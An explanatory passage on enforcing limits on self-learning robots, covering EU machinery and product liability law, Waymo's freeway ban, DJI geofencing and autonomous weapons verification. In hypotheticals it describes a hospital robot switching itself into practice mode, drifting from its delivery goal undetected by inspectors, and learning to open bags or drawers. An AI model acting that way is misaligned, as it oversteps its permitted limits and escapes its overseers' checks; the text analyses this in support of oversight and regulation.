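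If the regulation applies, the manufacturer has to include night practice in the defined task. The hospital can't add it later just because the robot can learn. In the training room, the task could cover a list of furniture and objects. The room can serve as the enclosed zone, but relying on staff to cut the power before they go in would be a weak safeguard. Based on the regulation's requirements for movable guards, a better safeguard would be a door switch that stops the robot whenever the door opens and keeps it from starting until the door is closed.

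In the corridor, the robot must detect people and be able to brake with every load the manufacturer allows. The regulation also requires that towed equipment not endanger anyone. A robot that has taught itself to tow a 120 kg trolley therefore can't use that skill until the manufacturer has assessed it, and something other than the learned policy should enforce the weight limit. The emergency stop must not create additional risks, so the manufacturer has to consider whether a sudden stop could spill hot tea, as well as the stopping distance.

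The robot's learning is switched off on the ward. A machine whose operating modes need different protective measures must have a selector that locks in each position, or another method that reserves some functions for certain operators. This requirement would be hard to reconcile with a robot that switched itself into practice mode because it estimated that it had left the ward. The hospital should give control of practice mode to its engineers.

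The manufacturer can assess this robot without a notified body because its distance filter is fixed code. If the hospital asks for a learning filter that recognises spills and warning cones, the manufacturer will probably need a notified body to assess it. The hospital's monthly release of new skills should go through the manufacturer, because if a release amounted to a substantial modification, the hospital would be responsible as if it had built the robot.

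The regulation is least effective at keeping a robot out of a patient's bag. Its requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, and it defines a hazard as a possible source of injury or damage to health. A robot that unzips a bag and photographs its contents may injure nobody. Data protection law covers the photographs, but the hospital needs its own prohibition to stop the robot from opening the bag.

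## Whether limits on robot autonomy can be enforced

A hospital can forbid its robot to open patients' bags, but the rule will have little effect unless someone notices when the robot breaks it and can respond. The same is true of the Machinery Regulation's rule on tasks and movement space, and of any limit that governments later place on robots that set their own goals.

### What enforcement needs

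Enforcing a limit takes five things:

1. A limit that people can observe. An inspector can measure whether a robot exceeds half a metre per second, but not whether it is "too curious".
2. Someone able to inspect it, with the skill, the access and the legal right to look.
3. A responsible party, meaning a person or company that must answer for a breach.
4. A sanction that outweighs the gain from breaking the limit. Suppose a hospital saves €50,000 a year by ignoring one. If inspectors catch one such hospital in four each year and fine it €100,000, the average penalty is €25,000, so ignoring the limit still pays.
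5. A way to stop robots already sold, because a ban on new sales leaves those robots at work.

The main kinds of limit do very differently on this test:

| Limit | Sign of a breach | Who could inspect it | Who answers, and what they could lose | Stopping robots already sold | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone | The robot is in the wrong place | Anyone nearby, or an official with a position log | The operator, who could lose access to the area | Bar them all from the area | Strong |
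| Speed | The robot moves too fast | Anyone with a measuring device | The operator or manufacturer, who could lose a permit | Lower the cap by update, or withdraw the model | Strong |
| Permitted goals | The robot practises something that isn't on the list | An engineer with access to its goals and recordings | Whoever approved the list, who could lose the right to run practice | Switch off practice, though learned skills may remain | Moderate |
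| Reproduction | A new robot has no birth record | An inspector at the reproduction centre | The centre's operator, who could lose its licence | Closing the centre leaves existing robots working | Strong with a single centre, weak without one |
| No change of final goal | None that anyone can rely on | Nobody yet | Unclear, if no person made the change | A stop button works, but nobody knows when to press it | Weak |

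These ratings assume the manufacturer is still in business. If it goes bankrupt, there may be no one who can send updates, and the hospital will have to rely on locked doors and the stop button.

### Why goals are hardest to inspect

Suppose the hospital robot's final goal is to complete deliveries, and an inspector wants to check that it hasn't changed to pleasing the staff. Staff like deliveries to arrive, so both goals usually lead to the same choices. If they agree in 99% of situations, an inspector who watches 50 randomly chosen decisions has about a 60% chance of seeing only choices that fit both goals (0.99⁵⁰). Even a detour to a friendly ward wouldn't prove that the goal had changed, because the robot might be avoiding a blocked corridor.

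An inspector can't reliably identify a robot's goals by reading its software, because an evolved controller may contain no stored goal and H-GRAIL's stored images can be ambiguous. The inspector also has no complete list of possible goals to look for. Van Lier and colleagues point out that a robot's intended purpose narrows the settings it works in but doesn't reveal everything it will learn there.

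A regulator could replace the ban on changing final goals with a rule that the reward function must stay the same. The inspector could check this by comparing the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with the approved one. This would reveal whether a technician had rewritten the reward function, but not whether the robot's behaviour had drifted without such a change, as when a delivery robot starts to seek signatures.

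Limits on what a robot does are easier to enforce than limits on the goals it sets, because enforcing them doesn't require knowing why the robot acted. For example, if a hospital robot isn't allowed beside a particular bed, its location is enough to show that it broke the rule.

### Driverless cars on California's freeways

Most experience of enforcing limits on autonomous machines comes from driverless cars, drones and weapons, none of which set their own goals. A passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car works out how to get there. These cases show only how well limits on autonomy can be enforced, and limits on self-set goals would probably be harder to enforce.

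In California, companies need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars on public roads. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the current rules. A company must test its cars with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each test phase takes at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars, and the company must also prepare a safety case. Driving 50,000 miles without a particular kind of incident would show with 95% confidence only that it happens less than once in about 16,700 miles.

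The state can therefore still act after it has issued a permit. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, and the weather its cars may drive in. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to send the manufacturer a notice. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

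On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred the driverless cars of Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from the state's freeways. The problems began in April, when Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in six incidents, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo suspended freeway driving and updated all 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June.

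The problem came back in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a second recall filing that lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another software update on 6 November. On 9 November, according to the recall documents, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates this to 5 November, before the update.) Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to overtake police officers who were deliberately slowing the traffic.

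KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that California's bar on Waymo freeway operations will stay until the company shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The company also paused freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the two recalls that followed, each covering all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. One concerns closed lanes, which Waymo is addressing for now by keeping its cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

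The DMV could enforce this limit because it concerns a place. Anyone can see a driverless car on a freeway, one company is responsible for all the cars, and that company loses business until it satisfies the regulator. The DMV wanted a narrower limit, which was to keep the cars out of closed lanes. Two rounds of software changes failed to do this because it depends on the car recognising a closed lane. The enforceable limit rules out a great deal of harmless driving. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and nobody was hurt in the construction zone incidents.

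Waymo has used broad limits as a stopgap before. When its cars had trouble with flooded roads, it tightened their weather limits and changed their maps while it worked on a permanent fix. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April (NHTSA, 2026). An earlier recall covered cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that the whole affected fleet had new software by the time the report was filed.

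Waymo can carry out recalls this quickly because it owns every car. If a manufacturer had sold 1,000 delivery robots to 400 hospitals, it would have to reach each hospital, and some would keep their robots offline. If 90% of the robots received an update within a month, 100 would still have the fault. Fewer people would also see a hospital robot malfunction. A driver filmed the Waymo car trying to pass the police, but probably nobody would film a robot in a storeroom at night.

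### Drones that no longer refuse to fly

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the American consumer drone market, used to limit where its drones could fly. Its geofencing software compared the drone's position with a map and kept it out of certain areas, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot had permission. On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced these no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. It said that final responsibility should rest with the pilot, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, does not require manufacturers to use geofencing. DJI had made a similar change in parts of Europe a year earlier.

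Flying in restricted airspace remained illegal after the change, but the drone no longer helped enforce the law. Brendan Schulman, who had run DJI's policy work, criticised the decision and said there was good evidence that geofencing had made flying safer.

Four days before the announcement, a DJI drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and punched a hole in its wing. The drone's pilot, Peter Akemann, had flown it out of his sight and into restricted airspace. He pleaded guilty, and a court later sent him to prison for 14 days. The end of the no-fly zones can't have caused the collision, because the collision came first. Akemann's lawyers said he had relied on the geofencing and it had failed, which suggests that trusting a limit too much can also be dangerous.

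It is hard to tell how the change affected safety. The FAA was already receiving more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, and an airline pilot who sees a drone seldom knows who made it or whether its software issued a warning. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones on national security grounds. Models already approved could stay on sale, and the decision did not restore the no-fly zones.

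Geofencing restricts a drone's human pilot more than the drone's own choices, but it shares a weakness with limits on robot autonomy. A manufacturer that adds either one voluntarily can remove it with an update, even from machines it has already sold. Regulators who want to rely on such a limit have to make it compulsory.

### Weapons and limits that lie in software

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to work on rules for autonomous weapons within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome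 as lacking any firm commitment.

Even binding rules would be hard to verify. Suppose a treaty required a person to approve every target. Two drones could have identical hardware and differ only in a software setting that determines whether they wait for approval. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but they can't see that setting from outside. Few governments would let them read the code, since it could show an enemy how to defeat the weapon, and a government that did could install a different version the next day. Observing strikes wouldn't settle the matter either, because one that a person approved can look the same as one that the software chose.

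Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would record every attack, including the evidence that a person had authorised it, and the government would give an international body a hash of the record. To protect military secrets, the government could keep the record itself private unless investigators questioned the attack. It would then have to give them the record, and they could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered it after the hash was made. But this can't show that the government recorded every attack, or that the person who approved an attack had time to think.

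Treaties can more easily limit things that inspectors can see, such as a weapon's range or how many weapons a country has. A hospital inspector has an easier job than a weapons inspector, because the law can require the hospital to let them in and the hospital is not a military rival. But both inspectors would have difficulty checking a limit that is only a setting in the robot's software.

### Who answers for what a robot has learned

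Enforcement also needs someone to hold responsible, and some philosophers doubt that there always is someone. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally hold the manufacturer or operator responsible because they control what the machine does. If the machine changes its own rules as it learns, neither of them may be able to predict or control its behaviour, so it seems unfair to blame them. Eiben and colleagues also link responsibility to control, and add that losing control can be a harm in itself because it undermines people's autonomy.

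Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose its own targets. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer ordered the attack but did not control which targets the weapon chose.
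- The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.

Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths, and concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical.

One reply is that the officer and the programmers do have control. Sven Nyholm has argued that people and robots usually act together, with people setting the robot's task, supervising it and deciding whether to keep using it. On this view, those people are responsible for what the robot does, much as a manager is responsible for a team. A related argument is that someone who releases an unpredictable machine is responsible for taking the risk, as a tiger's owner would be, even if they couldn't foresee the particular harm.

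Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Investigators would then know who had accepted responsibility, and that person might be more careful about when to use the weapon. But an organisation could choose a scapegoat with little power over the machine.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are several responsibility gaps, which need different remedies. It may be unclear whom to blame, who can explain what happened, who must answer to the public, or whose job it was to prevent the harm. A hospital can close most of these gaps beforehand by naming the engineer who approves new skills and the manager who must account for accidents, but it can't guarantee that someone will deserve blame. John Danaher has warned that people who want someone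 to punish after a robot causes harm may target a person who did nothing wrong.

The argument from risk seems to answer Matthias in most cases involving robots like the hospital's. Even if nobody foresaw that the robot would open a drawer of scalpels, somebody decided to let it practise near patients. A responsibility gap is more plausible when a robot is many generations into an evolutionary process, or when everyone involved took reasonable care.

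Some have proposed holding the robot itself liable. Mahler recounts that the European Parliament, in a 2017 resolution, questioned whether increasingly autonomous robots are still mere tools. It also asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated ones. Holding the robot liable would do little for an injured patient, because a robot has no money unless someone gives it some. Manufacturers could also use the robot's legal status to shield their own assets.

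### What the Product Liability Directive does about learning

A patient can receive compensation without a court deciding who deserves blame. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires.

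The previous directive, from 1985, suited products that stay much as they were when they left the factory. The new one deals with continued learning in several ways:

- When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's explanatory text adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that the behaviour causes.
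- A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale. It can't use that defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A manufacturer that is able to send updates generally counts as having control.
- Learning can amount to a substantial modification, in which case the law treats the product as newly marketed. The usual ten-year limit on claims then starts again.
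- Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it doesn't. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.

Suppose the hospital robot teaches itself to open drawers and leaves one open, and a confused patient cuts a hand on a scalpel. The manufacturer is unlikely to succeed in arguing that the robot couldn't open drawers when it left the factory, because the robot was already able to learn hazardous skills when it was sold. The manufacturer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that the directive allows but member states may restrict. This defence also looks weak, because the manufacturer knew that the robot would acquire skills nobody had assessed, even if it didn't think of drawers.

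If the hospital had substantially modified the robot without the manufacturer's consent, for instance by removing the list of permitted practice objects, it would be liable as if it were the manufacturer. It would avoid liability only if it could show that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover an invasion of privacy by itself, so a patient whose bag the robot searched would have to use data protection law or national law. Organisations can't claim under the directive, so the hospital couldn't use it to recover the price of a broken trolley. Many small harms will never reach a court, since few patients would sue over one night of bad sleep. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew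 it in 2025.

The threat of paying compensation gives manufacturers a reason to limit their robots' autonomy, but a court case may take years. Someone has to stop the other robots of the same model in the meantime.

### Licences, registers, recorders and insurance

California's experience supports licensing robots for a particular use in a particular place. A regulator could license the hospital robot to make deliveries everywhere but to practise only in the training room. If something went wrong, the regulator could withdraw permission to practise without stopping deliveries, so it could act early with little disruption. Van Lier and colleagues' proposal for pet-style licences would extend the idea to homes, but inspectors can't enter homes as easily as they can watch a freeway.

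A licence works better with a register that links each robot to an owner, and Parliament also requested one in 2017. The manufacturer would use the register to contact owners in a recall. If 3,000 robots are in use and a tenth have new owners who are not in the register, a recall will miss 300 of them. One remedy is to require a valid registration before the manufacturer provides repairs or updates, though that could leave an unregistered robot without a safety fix.

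A register needs a reliable way to identify each robot. China's planned humanoid standard would require a code that nobody can alter. In the United States, most drones that need registration must already broadcast an identity and position during flight. The broadcast helps police find the pilot, but it doesn't control what the drone does. A permanent code identifies only the robot's body, while the hospital robot's software changes every night. The register should therefore include a hash of the approved software version, so that an inspector can tell whether the robot beside the bed is running that version.

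Mandatory recorders would help enforce limits that inspectors can't observe directly. Eiben and colleagues note that people can monitor robots far more closely than animals, by logging what the robots sense and communicate and even their internal processes. The Machinery Regulation requires a record of safety decisions. To cover self-set goals, a regulator would need to add when the robot adopted each goal and which goals it practised. The recorder should store this information where the learning software can't change it. The law would also have to restrict who may watch the recordings, because patients would appear in them.

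Insurance ensures there is money for victims and can reward caution. Suppose 1,000 robots each have a 1 in 500 chance of injuring someone in a year, and the average claim is €200,000. The insurer should expect two claims a year, which would cost it €400 per robot before its own expenses. It could offer a discount to hospitals that switch off the robots' learning on the wards, which would give them a financial reason to adopt that limit.

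But insurers set prices using records of past losses, and few exist for robots that set their own goals. They also rely on accidents being mostly independent. If an update gave every robot the same fault and led to 50 claims in a month, the bill would be €10 million, or 25 years of those premiums. Insurers might respond by refusing to cover robots that learn after sale, which would amount to a private ban. Governments could prevent that with a compensation fund, another of Parliament's suggestions, but a fund that charged every manufacturer the same would remove the reward for building safer robots.

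### Owners who change their robots

All of these measures work best when the robot stays roughly as the manufacturer sold it. Owners modify machines for good reasons, including repairs, research and adding stricter limits. A hospital might want its robot to stay one metre from patients instead of half a metre. A law against all modifications would prevent this and leave owners dependent on the manufacturer, as DJI's customers were when the company removed its no-fly zones.

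It makes more sense to regulate changes by their effect, as the Product Liability Directive does with substantial modifications. This gives a hospital or repair company a good reason to be careful, but does less to deter a private owner with no insurance and few assets.

Openly available software is harder to control because nobody can recall every copy. The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a learning program isn't liable under it. A company that builds the program into a robot it sells is liable for defects in the robot, including defects in the program. But if a hobbyist assembles a robot at home from such software and ordinary parts, there may be no manufacturer to hold liable, no register entry and no remote stop.

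For those robots, enforcement depends mainly on controlling access to places and physical parts. A hospital can refuse entry to any robot without a valid identity and approved software, whoever built it. Regulators can require permits for unusually powerful motors, as long as those motors have few other uses. An owner could still run an unapproved robot in a private garage. The authorities might learn of it only after an accident, so the risk to other people would depend largely on how strong the robot was and whether it could leave the garage.
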